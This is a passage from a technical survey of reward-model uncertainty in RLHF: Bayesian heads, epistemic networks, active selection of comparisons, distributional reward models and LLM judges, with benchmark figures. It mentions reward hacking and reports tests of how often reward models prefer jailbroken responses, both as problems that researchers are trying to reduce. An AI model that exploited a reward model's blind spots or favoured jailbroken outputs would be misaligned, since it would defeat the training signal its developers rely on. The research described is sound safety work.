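| 10–0 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 500–500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000–0 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.002 |

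At 5–5, the factor is 0.25, so $H$ is 3.5. At 10–0, the factor is about 0.14, so $H$ is about 2.4. The contested 5–5 pair has the smaller standard deviation, so it looks more certain by this measure.

This is correct as a statement about the weight. A 5–5 split is about 77 times less likely at a margin of 2 than at a margin of 0, so it is good evidence that the margin is near zero. A unanimous 10–0 vote shows that the margin is large but gives little information about how large, because it would happen 62% of the time at a margin of 3 and 94% at a margin of 5. A weaker prior widens the gap between the standard deviations. At a prior precision of 0.1, they are 0.62 for the split vote and 1.53 for the unanimous one.

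The margin's standard deviation is a misleading sign of disagreement. A system that asked the user whenever it was high would ask about the pair on which everyone agrees. Converting to probabilities reverses the order, as the last column of the table shows, because a change in the margin moves the probability most when the probability is near 0.5. But the probability's standard deviation also shrinks as votes accumulate. After 1,000 votes, it is 0.02 for the evenly split pair, well below the 0.09 for the pair with ten unanimous votes. The probability of 0.50 is itself the evidence of a split, and a single-score model provides it without any Bayesian calculation.

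### Dropout and epistemic networks

Dropout sampling produces a spread of scores from one trained network by scoring the response repeatedly, each time with a different random selection of units switched off. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate. If the example's single feature drops out 10% of the time, and the network scales it up the rest of the time to keep the average score the same, the standard deviation of the margin is a third of the fitted weight. For a given weight, this standard deviation stays the same however many votes support that weight. It is zero for both a 5–5 vote and a 500–500 vote, because an even vote gives a fitted weight of zero.

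An epistemic neural network takes an additional random input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives a different reward function. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a simple version in which the index selects one network from an ensemble of ten small networks on top of a frozen language model. A penalty keeps each network near its random starting weights, and the penalty's strength per example falls as data accumulate. The networks can therefore stay different where there are few votes and converge where there are many.

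Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by scoring the probability the networks gave to several labels jointly, as well as to each label alone. Suppose half the networks give response A a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. Their average prediction for a single vote is 0.50, the same as that of a model that always gives 0.50. But they predict that two voters will agree 98% of the time, while the other model predicts 50%. In the experiment, the epistemic network did about as well as an ordinary reward model on single labels and much better on joint ones.

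That kind of score could help separate human disagreement from missing knowledge. The labels in this experiment came from a simulator, but researchers could apply the same score to datasets with several human votes per pair.

### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers a Bayesian linear head without the weighting factor, an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout with 20 random selections. The dropout method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method scores a response by how much more likely training has made it.

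The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter and dropout methods need more compute, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They tuned every method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained on the Skywork preference data (77,000 pairs) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). They ran the final test on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

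Each method gives a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which form an interval $r \pm \beta u$. The highest plausible probability of preferring A combines the upper end of A's interval with the lower end of B's:

$$\bar p = \sigma\big((r_A + \beta u_A) - (r_B - \beta u_B)\big)$$

The expected bound calibration error groups these upper limits into bins and measures how far the observed frequency exceeds the average limit. It counts only violations, so a model that gave every pair an interval from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score. The formula also adds the two uncertainties even when they would cancel out of the margin, as in the example with the embeddings (5, 1) and (5, 0), so the intervals are wider than the margin requires. The researchers set $\beta$ to 2 for the small-head ensemble and for dropout, but to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Half a standard deviation either side of the mean covers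 only 38% of a normal distribution, so the Bayesian intervals no longer have their standard meaning.

To reward useful intervals, *RewardUQ* introduces a ranking score. A prediction is confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If $T$ predictions are right and $F$ are wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ of these are confident, the score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

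If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident on 40 of those and on 4 of the 20 pairs it gets wrong, its score is 40/84 − 4/36 ≈ 0.37.

No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Bayesian head came first in most, but fell behind the small-head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with Skywork models than with general-purpose Qwen3 models, as we'd expect if their uncertainty estimates can only be as good as the embeddings. With Qwen3, the adapter ensemble and the dropout method did better because they also train the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence, since confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

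The ECE was typically below 0.10. The bound error was typically below 0.04, and below 0.01 for two representative models. The main exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error rose sharply. An ECE just under 0.10 is only moderately good, since it allows an average gap of almost ten percentage points.

These results reveal little about human disagreement. Each RewardBench pair has only one response labeled as better, so the labels can't show whether a calibrated probability of 0.80 reflects the model's limits or a fifth of people preferring the other response. Part of the training signal also comes from UltraFeedback, which consists of AI feedback rather than human judgments.

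The ranking score can even penalize a model that predicts disagreement correctly. Suppose a model predicted every preference share exactly and had enough data for its intervals to shrink to almost zero width. Nearly all of its predictions would count as confident, including those on pairs that split people 55 to 45. Whenever the recorded label came from the 45% minority, the model would lose points for a confident error. *RewardUQ* treats variation in votes as random noise around a fixed reward function, so its intervals are only meant to cover uncertainty about that function.

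### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Active learning is a more practical test of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving's ensemble did no better than random selection, but later researchers found gains. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflicting results.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used human comparisons of Reddit summaries, as Gleave and Irving had. They trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and selected 320 pairs at a time from a pool of about 92,000. Choosing the pairs on which the members disagreed most, measured by entropy, again did no better than random choice on Reddit data. The pool had only about 14,000 different prompts, and roughly 30% of the selections in each batch repeated a prompt. If the members disagree about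 one summary of a post, they probably disagree about others too, so many of the comparisons in a batch provide similar information.

Melo and colleagues therefore added a term that favours prompts unlike those already selected. The new method matched the predictive performance of random selection with 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on news summaries, which were absent from the training pool. The reduction on Reddit data was about the same for models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. Removing either the new term or the ensemble's disagreement made the results worse, so the variety of prompts alone doesn't explain the gain.

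Repeated prompts explain the failure of the simpler rule in this experiment better than they explain Gleave and Irving's result. Gleave and Irving used their ensemble to choose from only 16 random comparisons at a time, which would rarely include several close duplicates. Choosing from so few comparisons also limits how much any selection rule can gain, and that may be the more important difference.

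Melo and colleagues also tried replacing the disagreement between members with the total uncertainty of the prediction, which includes label noise, and got much worse results. Like Gleave and Irving, they blame noisy labels, since people agree on only 60% to 75% of such comparisons. This is good evidence that splitting the uncertainty helps in practice. It doesn't establish that the discarded part measures human disagreement, because the researchers didn't compare it with several votes on the same pair.

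Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a larger gain. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the epistemic network determined which two to compare. The best rule, double Thompson sampling, picks two of the ten small networks at random and compares the response each scores highest. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that random pairs reached after 30,000.

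A second rule chose the two responses for which the networks' predicted probabilities varied most, much like Gleave and Irving's variance rule. It did well early on but later fell far behind because it kept gathering information about poor responses, which improves the model's predictions but not its choice of the best response. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured success by the quality of the chosen response, which favored a rule that concentrated on promising candidates. Their model could also choose among thousands of possible pairs for each prompt instead of a few ready-made comparisons.

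However, the votes in this experiment came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro, and the same simulator judged the final responses. The simulator draws each vote at random from a Bradley–Terry probability, which is the kind of noise that the epistemic network assumes. Two draws on the same pair match about 62% of the time, which corresponds to a split of roughly 74 to 26. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the mismatches as variation between raters because they expect that one person would rarely give inconsistent answers, but the small study of repeated judgments described earlier suggests that people often do. The simulator also contains no individual raters, so it can't represent lasting differences between them.

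*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, again with simulated votes. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched conventional training on 200,000. But the new method also updated the policy continuously and added a small constant to each training signal to keep performance from collapsing, so the tenfold gain is not due to uncertainty alone. The researchers expect a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation.

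The evidence for a Laplace head in particular is weaker. Cercola and colleagues used one to choose comparisons for a 70-million-parameter model, with another reward model acting as the annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, their best setting averaged 59.7% accuracy over three runs, against 56.1% for random pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. When choosing the second response, the best setting in this larger test favoured strong candidates and gave no weight to the variance of the predicted probability. Choosing by variance alone reached 58.7%.

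Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no advantage from active selection when training models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, although selection made each training cycle about 20 times slower. They suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. This result counts against active selection in general more than against Bayesian heads. Their method picks prompts on which the policy's outputs vary widely, then the pairs with the largest reward margins, and neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty.

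### Newer Bayesian methods

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses *RewardUQ*'s implementation of an epistemic network to decide which comparisons to collect. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) maintains a distribution over the reward and updates it using a few example preferences supplied with the request. If the examples came from one person, the remaining uncertainty would be about that person's preferences, which is more useful to an assistant than uncertainty about an average annotator's.

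Bayesian uncertainty doesn't automatically make training more cautious, because the effect depends on how a developer uses the reward distribution. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that a standard Bayesian treatment can raise the effective reward of uncertain responses. This treatment takes $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal, where $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and averages it over the possible rewards. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2, the average reward is −1, but the effective reward is $\ln\big((1 + e^{-2})/2\big) \approx -0.57$. Training on that value would push the policy towards responses the reward model can't score reliably.

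*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) is the extension most relevant to human disagreement. It keeps a distribution over the last layer's weights to represent epistemic uncertainty, and it also makes each response's internal representation random to capture ambiguity in the preference data. The ordinary Bayesian head has no separate component for this ambiguity. But a large average margin with a lot of randomness can predict the same vote share as a small margin with none. If a dataset has only one vote per pair, both may fit it about equally well, so the random component could absorb other errors in the model.

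## Reward models that predict a distribution

A distributional reward model predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the approach to represent hidden context, which is information that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input. If some people value a response and others dislike it, its distribution should be wide and stay wide however much data the developer collects, whereas the spread of an ensemble or a Bayesian head should shrink with more data. In tests on real votes, distributional models identify contested pairs somewhat better than chance, and their success seems to depend heavily on the kind of labels used in training.

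### Distributional preference learning

The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, distributional preference learning (DPL), comes in two forms. In the mean-and-variance form, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, which define a normal distribution of rewards. To predict a comparison, the method imagines drawing one reward for each response, independently, and letting the larger one win:

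$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 at zero and about 0.84 at one. The loss for each comparison is the negative log probability of the observed choice. If every response had the same standard deviation, the model would be almost the same as a Bradley–Terry model.

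Separate standard deviations let the model fit preferences that a single score cannot. In the earlier example of the admissions assistant, 60% of customers rank campus visits first and 40% rank them last, while everyone prefers the aid overview to the Pell Grant description. The best Bradley–Terry model was wrong by about 0.18 on every comparison. A mean-and-variance model can give campus visits a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, the overview a mean of 0, and the grant description a mean of −0.02, with standard deviations of 0.005 for the last two. The predicted shares are then 0.60 for campus visits over the overview, 0.61 for campus visits over the grant description, and 0.998 for the overview over the grant description. The true shares are 0.60, 0.60 and 1. The large standard deviation also correctly identifies campus visits as the divisive topic.

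The categorical form replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of reward values. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i,j} \hat p(u_i \mid a)\,\hat p(u_j \mid b)\,w_{ij}$$

where $a$ is the chosen response, $b$ is the rejected one, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, 0 if $u_i < u_j$ and ½ if they are equal. This form can represent two camps directly, by putting half the probability at each end of the scale. But the loss uses only the order of the ten values. A developer could space them differently and get exactly the same predictions with different means and variances.

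To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the explained-variance statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean rewards across responses, and the second term in the denominator is the average variance within a response's distribution. A value near 1 means the text of the responses accounts for nearly all the variation in reward. In the researchers' synthetic experiment with numbered options, DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the options that divided people.

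### Mixing helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested DPL on Anthropic's HH dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one part of the data and the more harmless response in the other. A model trained on both parts doesn't receive the labelling criterion, so the criterion should be hidden context. In the original data, however, the prompts revealed the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. They therefore used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the original criterion instead, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

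They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models on each kind of label and on the combination:

| Training labels | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Explained variance fell in both forms of DPL when the researchers mixed the criteria, so DPL detected the mixture without being given any information about it. The absolute values are much less informative, since explained variance for helpfulness labels alone is 0.63 in one form and 0.89 in the other, and the categorical figure depends on the arbitrary spacing of the ten rewards. The variance of the means may also include differences between prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot determine.

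The researchers next tried using the distributions to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. They collected 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one jailbroken, and counted how often a reward model scored the jailbroken one higher. For risk-averse scoring, they replaced the mean with the 1% quantile, the value that a draw from the distribution falls below 1% of the time. In a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

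| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

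Without risk aversion, both distributional models did worse than the single-score model, which preferred the jailbroken response in 47 pairs. With risk aversion, the mean-and-variance model preferred it in 38 pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The categorical model preferred it in 25, which is a clearer improvement.

Penalizing spread works here because the divisive responses are the harmful ones. It would backfire in the Pell Grant example, where the information benefits students by 1.2 points on average. The standard deviation is 4.4, because a minority of students gain a lot and the rest lose a little. A mean-and-variance model with these values would put the 1% quantile at about −9, although no student loses more than 1 point. A risk-averse system using this model would never show the information.

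None of this establishes that DPL detects disagreement between people. The hidden context was which of two written instructions was used, GPT-3.5 supplied many of the labels, and the two criteria conflicted far more systematically than annotators' tastes usually do. Explained variance would also fall if individual annotators were inconsistent, because the text of a response would then predict less well whether it wins.

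### The identification problem

If people split 50–50 between two responses, a mean-and-variance model fits this perfectly with equal means and any standard deviations, because $\Phi(0)$ is 0.5 whatever the denominator. The split therefore doesn't determine whether both responses are divisive or everyone finds them equally good. The means must be equal only because the model assumes normal distributions. In a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, one response is worth 0 to everyone, and the other is worth either 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, or 1 to half and −3 to the rest. People split evenly in both cases, but the other response is better on average in the first case and worse in the second.

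Variance affects the predictions only when the means differ. If two responses each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their means differ by 1, the one with the higher mean wins about 92% of the time. If that response's standard deviation were 2 instead, it would win only about 69% of the time.

That 69% is still ambiguous, since a response with a standard deviation of 0.5 would also win 69% of the time if its mean were only 0.34 higher. A comparison with a third response helps:

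| Response | Against a reference | Against a reference 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lead of 1, standard deviation 2 | 69% | 83% |
| Mean lead of 0.34, standard deviation 0.5 | 69% | 97% |

(Both references have a standard deviation of 0.5.)

The divisive response's share of votes rises less when it is compared with a weaker response, because some people dislike it whatever the alternative. Even so, with 25 votes on the second comparison, the standard error at 83% would be about 0.07, which is barely small enough to distinguish the two explanations.

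Each of the $n$ responses to a prompt has an unknown mean and variance, but in general the zero point and scale of the rewards are arbitrary, which leaves $2n - 2$ unknowns. Comparing every pair of responses provides $n(n-1)/2$ preference shares. Two responses provide one share for two unknowns, and three responses provide three shares for four unknowns. At least four responses are needed to provide as many shares as unknowns. Many preference datasets have only two responses to each prompt, so the network has to infer variance from patterns across prompts. It might learn, for instance, that long bulleted lists win less reliably than their average reward suggests.

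Even a variance learned this way may not come from disagreement. If the network can't check arithmetic, it can't distinguish the confident-looking solutions that win their comparisons from those that lose, so a wide distribution fits the data even if annotators agree on every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that DPL isn't meant to capture uncertainty from limited data, but nothing in the loss prevents the model's own limitations from increasing the variance.

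### Graded labels and every annotator's vote

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance model's training labels so that it predicts how strongly an annotator prefers a response as well as which one they prefer. The model treats the difference $r_A - r_B$ as normally distributed and divides its range into bands. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything larger is a significant preference for A. The bands below −0.5 mirror these for B. Training fits the predicted probability of each label to the proportion of annotators who gave it.

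The bands fix the scale of the rewards, so one evenly split pair can now reveal a wide distribution. With equal means, the model predicts:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

A forced choice would produce a 50–50 split in both rows. The graded votes still don't show which of the two responses is divisive, because they determine only the spread of the difference.

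Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption of independent rewards. An annotator who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. During training, the variance of the difference is therefore

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where the correlation $\rho$ is the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned. Without this correction, a unanimous tie would force both responses to have narrow distributions. With it, two responses can each be divisive and still tie, because the same people like both.

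The researchers' second model is a classifier that predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings of each HelpSteer2 response, without using comparisons. Several ratings of one response show directly how much opinions of it vary, which removes the identification problem.

To find contested pairs, the mean-and-variance model uses $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, where low values indicate disagreement and the researchers tuned $\lambda$ on 500 separate pairs. The classifier multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. Zhang and colleagues tested both on the same held-out pairs as their single-score models, again looking for significant preferences on both sides:

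| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL, original mean-and-variance loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance with graded labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-score models trained in the same experiment had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49. With standard errors of about 0.04, the results of 0.615 and 0.648 are clearly better than guessing, and 0.582 probably is. The advantage of graded labels over the original DPL loss is less certain. It's only 0.009 on HelpSteer2, and the 0.066 on MultiPref could be due to chance. The original loss also produced unusually low accuracy in this experiment, although it matched a single-score model in tests by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It may therefore have done poorly here because the baseline was badly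 trained.

The classifier did best, but it had an advantage. HelpSteer2 derives its preferences from the same kind of ratings that the classifier predicts, so the classifier's training target was close to the definition of a contested pair.

### How useful is an AUROC of 0.65?

Suppose a system can ask users about 200 of 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are strongly contested. Picking at random would find 30 of them. If the scores of contested and other pairs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model with an AUROC of 0.615 would find about 46, and one with 0.648 about 52. Even with the better model, the system would miss about 98 contested pairs and use about 148 of its 200 questions on pairs that aren't strongly contested. This might be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to extra annotators, where a wasted question costs a little money, but it's too weak for deciding when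 to interrupt a user.

The improvement looks less impressive beside a result for Nemotron, a much larger single-score model with 70 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues used small margins as the sign of disagreement, Nemotron had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref, which is low enough to be unlikely by chance. Treating *large* margins as the sign of disagreement would instead give 0.600, nearly as good as the mean-and-variance model's 0.615. This reversal is a guess made after seeing the result, and it would not help Skywork, the other large public model in the test, which scored 0.494. Still, it suggests that a distributional model could reach 0.615 partly by detecting that two responses are very different, without learning much about who would prefer which.

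Even a model that ranks pairs well can understate disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts 10% and 20% for two items that 40% and 50% of annotators label positive. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how closely their predicted vote shares matched the actual ones, so their results can't show whether a developer could set a threshold such as "ask if more than 30% of people would disagree."

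The researchers tested the classifier on a practical task, finding divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They scored responses from five leading language models, averaged the scores for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused. Eight were ambiguous requests. The researchers didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it's unclear how much the classifier helped. But in their sample of contested HelpSteer2 pairs, ambiguity was a cause of disagreement about five times as often as complying versus refusing. The classifier's highest scores therefore seem to pick out prompts that some models refuse much more readily than requests that need clarification.

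### Quantiles, bins and diffusion

Later models mostly change the shape of the distribution. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier alternatives. URM predicts a normal distribution, DPRM predicts probabilities for a set of reward bins, and QRM predicts quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 50% and 90% of rewards should fall below. A quantile model can represent lopsided distributions, but its estimates can cross, so that the predicted 50% value is below the 10% value.

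Wang and colleagues instead generate rewards by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, they add random noise to a known rating, and a small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy rating and a language model's embedding of the text. To score a new response, the network turns random noise into a reward in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can form any number of separate clusters.

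On HelpSteer2, the researchers compared these samples with the individual ratings that annotators gave each response. For helpfulness, the average Wasserstein distance (how far the predicted distribution would have to shift to match the ratings) was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the distances were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did slightly better on the two other measures of distance. A model can reduce these distances by predicting the average rating better, so they don't isolate how well it predicts disagreement.

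A second test is more direct. Wang and colleagues checked how often the samples for a response formed separate clusters:

| Annotators' helpfulness ratings | Responses with clustered samples |
|---|---|
| Within 1 point of each other | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% |

The trend is in the right direction, but clusters are common even when annotators agree. Ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of all responses, and the table implies about 53% for responses with clusters. As a yes-or-no detector of such differences, clustering has an AUROC of about 0.59. The mean-and-variance model of Zhang and colleagues has a similar score, although the two tests define disagreement differently. Wang and colleagues didn't run URM, DPRM or QRM on these ratings. They compared the diffusion model with URM and QRM only on benchmarks that test whether a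 model picks the right response, not whether its distribution resembles human votes. On those benchmarks, URM averaged 66.1, the diffusion model 66.2 and an 8-billion-parameter QRM 64.1.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on ordinary comparisons, which contain no ratings to add noise to. They gave each chosen response an artificial rating of 0.5 and each rejected response one of −0.5. A type of response that wins half its comparisons therefore gets each rating half the time, and the model should learn two clusters even if every annotator was indifferent and picked at random. Flexible distributions do not solve the identification problem, and here they could make indifference look like polarization.

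Risk-averse scoring, which here meant subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, improved this model's choice among several responses in all nine settings that Wang and colleagues tested, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

*Z-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model for images that predicts probabilities for the score bins of a rubric. It treats these probabilities as the model's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, not as an observed distribution of annotators' scores.

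*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), which covers graded ratings more generally, reports a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance. Training on whole rating distributions worked about as well as training directly on the variance, provided the loss accounted for the distance between ratings. But the models often underestimated disagreement on the items a system most needs to recognize, those that divided annotators into opposing sides.

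### Sets of whole reward functions

A separate distribution for each response leaves out which rewards belong to the same person. Suppose half of the annotators rate generously and half strictly:

| Pair | Generous annotators | Strict annotators | Share who prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two explanations, one slightly clearer | 1.1 and 1.0 | −1.0 and −1.1 | 100% |

Each explanation has a wide distribution of rewards, yet everyone prefers the clearer one. If the two rewards were drawn independently, the clearer explanation would get only 75% of the votes, or 53% if the distributions were replaced with normal ones that had the same means and variances. Suppose instead that half of the annotators rate a long answer 1 and a short answer −1, and the rest do the reverse. The distributions are almost the same as for the two explanations, but annotators split evenly between the two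 answers.

A set of complete reward functions distinguishes these cases. Each function scores every response as one person would, and the predicted share of people who prefer A to B is the weighted fraction of functions that rank A above B. Two functions can represent the generous and strict annotators, and another two can represent the annotators who like long answers and those who like short ones. Three functions can reproduce the voting cycle that no single score can fit.

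Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibrated ensembles are sets of reward functions trained to match the share of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair. Because the ensembles learn only from these vote shares, developers can train them on anonymous data, but the ensembles can't distinguish a population split into two camps from one in which each person is undecided. If everyone chose between two answers by tossing a coin, a well-fitted ensemble would still contain some functions that always prefer the first answer and others that always prefer the second.

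Halpern and colleagues also point out that an ensemble can match every pairwise share and still fail to predict people's favourites among three or more responses. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. If the population were instead divided equally among all six possible rankings, every pair would still split 50–50, but B would be the favourite of a third of the people. To distinguish these populations, a developer would need richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best response from a larger set. The difference matters for best-of-N sampling, which selects one response from several candidates.

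### Inferring an annotator's type

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use several answers from the same annotator to learn what that person likes. An encoder network reads the annotator's past comparisons and outputs a distribution over a hidden vector $z$, which represents the annotator's type. A second network, the decoder, predicts the reward $r(x, y, z)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$ for that type. Training maximizes

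$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(D_h \mid z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons by annotator $h$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution, and $p(z)$ is a prior that describes annotators in general. The first term favours types that explain the annotator's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes types that stray from the prior without good reason.

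This structure distinguishes two sources of a 50–50 prediction: disagreement between users and inconsistency within each user. Suppose half of all users choose long answers 90% of the time and the other half choose short answers 90% of the time. For a new user, the predicted chance of choosing the long answer is 0.50. If the user picks a long answer once, the probability that they belong to the first group rises to 0.90, and the predicted chance that they choose the long answer next time rises to 0.82. After two such choices, the prediction is 0.89. If every user instead chose long answers half the time, the prediction would stay at 0.50 however many choices a user made. A model with only a mean and a variance for each response makes the same prediction for every user, so it can't use a user's earlier answers to determine that the next question is unnecessary.

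Poddar and colleagues report that their models predicted preferences 10–25% better than ordinary reward models and DPL on language tasks with conflicting preferences. They also used uncertainty about a user's type to choose which comparisons to ask about. But Zhang and colleagues note that this work, like the original DPL paper, simulated disagreement using features and frequencies the researchers chose. A few clearly defined types are much easier to discover than the mixture of taste, interpretation and inconsistency in real votes.

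The hidden type can also stop affecting the model's predictions. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that the encoder sometimes gives all annotators nearly the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. If the decoder can explain most choices from the prompt and responses alone, $z$ adds little, and the penalty term pulls every annotator's distribution towards the prior. The model then behaves like one that gives each response a single score. In the paper's experiments, the types merged on a varied dataset with two or four simulated types of user. On a simpler dataset about preferences for pets, they stayed separate with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but merged with an 8-billion-parameter one.

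Kim and Kim detected the collapse by reversing all of an annotator's choices, which creates an imaginary person with opposite tastes. A working encoder should give this person a very different type. The mean of $z$ changed sign in the successful runs but barely moved in the collapsed ones. Their remedy adds a training penalty when reversed choices don't produce a mirrored mean, and changes how strongly the inferred type affects the reward. They report less collapse and better predictions. The reversal test needs no extra human labels, so a developer could run it before relying on any uncertainty estimate that depends on the user's type.

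## Language-model judges that state a probability

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to choose the better of two responses. Unlike a reward model, it can also answer direct questions about other people, such as what proportion of users would prefer response A. Its answers to this question predict human votes better than its confidence in its own verdict does, but still poorly. The best results come from judges trained to match another AI model's votes.

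### Four ways to get a probability

The quickest method uses token probabilities. The developer asks the judge to answer "A" or "B" and reads the scores $z_A$ and $z_B$ that the model gives each letter as its next token. The probability of A is then $\sigma(z_A - z_B)$, the same formula that turns a reward margin into a probability. Many commercial models don't reveal these scores. If a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model reaches the letter, so the probability is close to 0 or 1.

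A developer can instead ask the judge to write its confidence as a number, with or without reasoning first. This works with any model. A third method runs the judge repeatedly, with some randomness, and counts how often it picks A. Ten runs can only produce multiples of 0.1, and they take ten times the compute. Finally, the developer can train the judge to write a number that matches the preference share.

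The untrained methods often don't measure the preference share. Suppose a judge has learned that 70% of people prefer A. If the developer asks which response is better, the judge may pick A in ten out of ten runs, with a token probability of 0.99, because A is the correct answer to that question. To get the 70%, the developer has to ask what share of people prefer A or train the judge to give that share.

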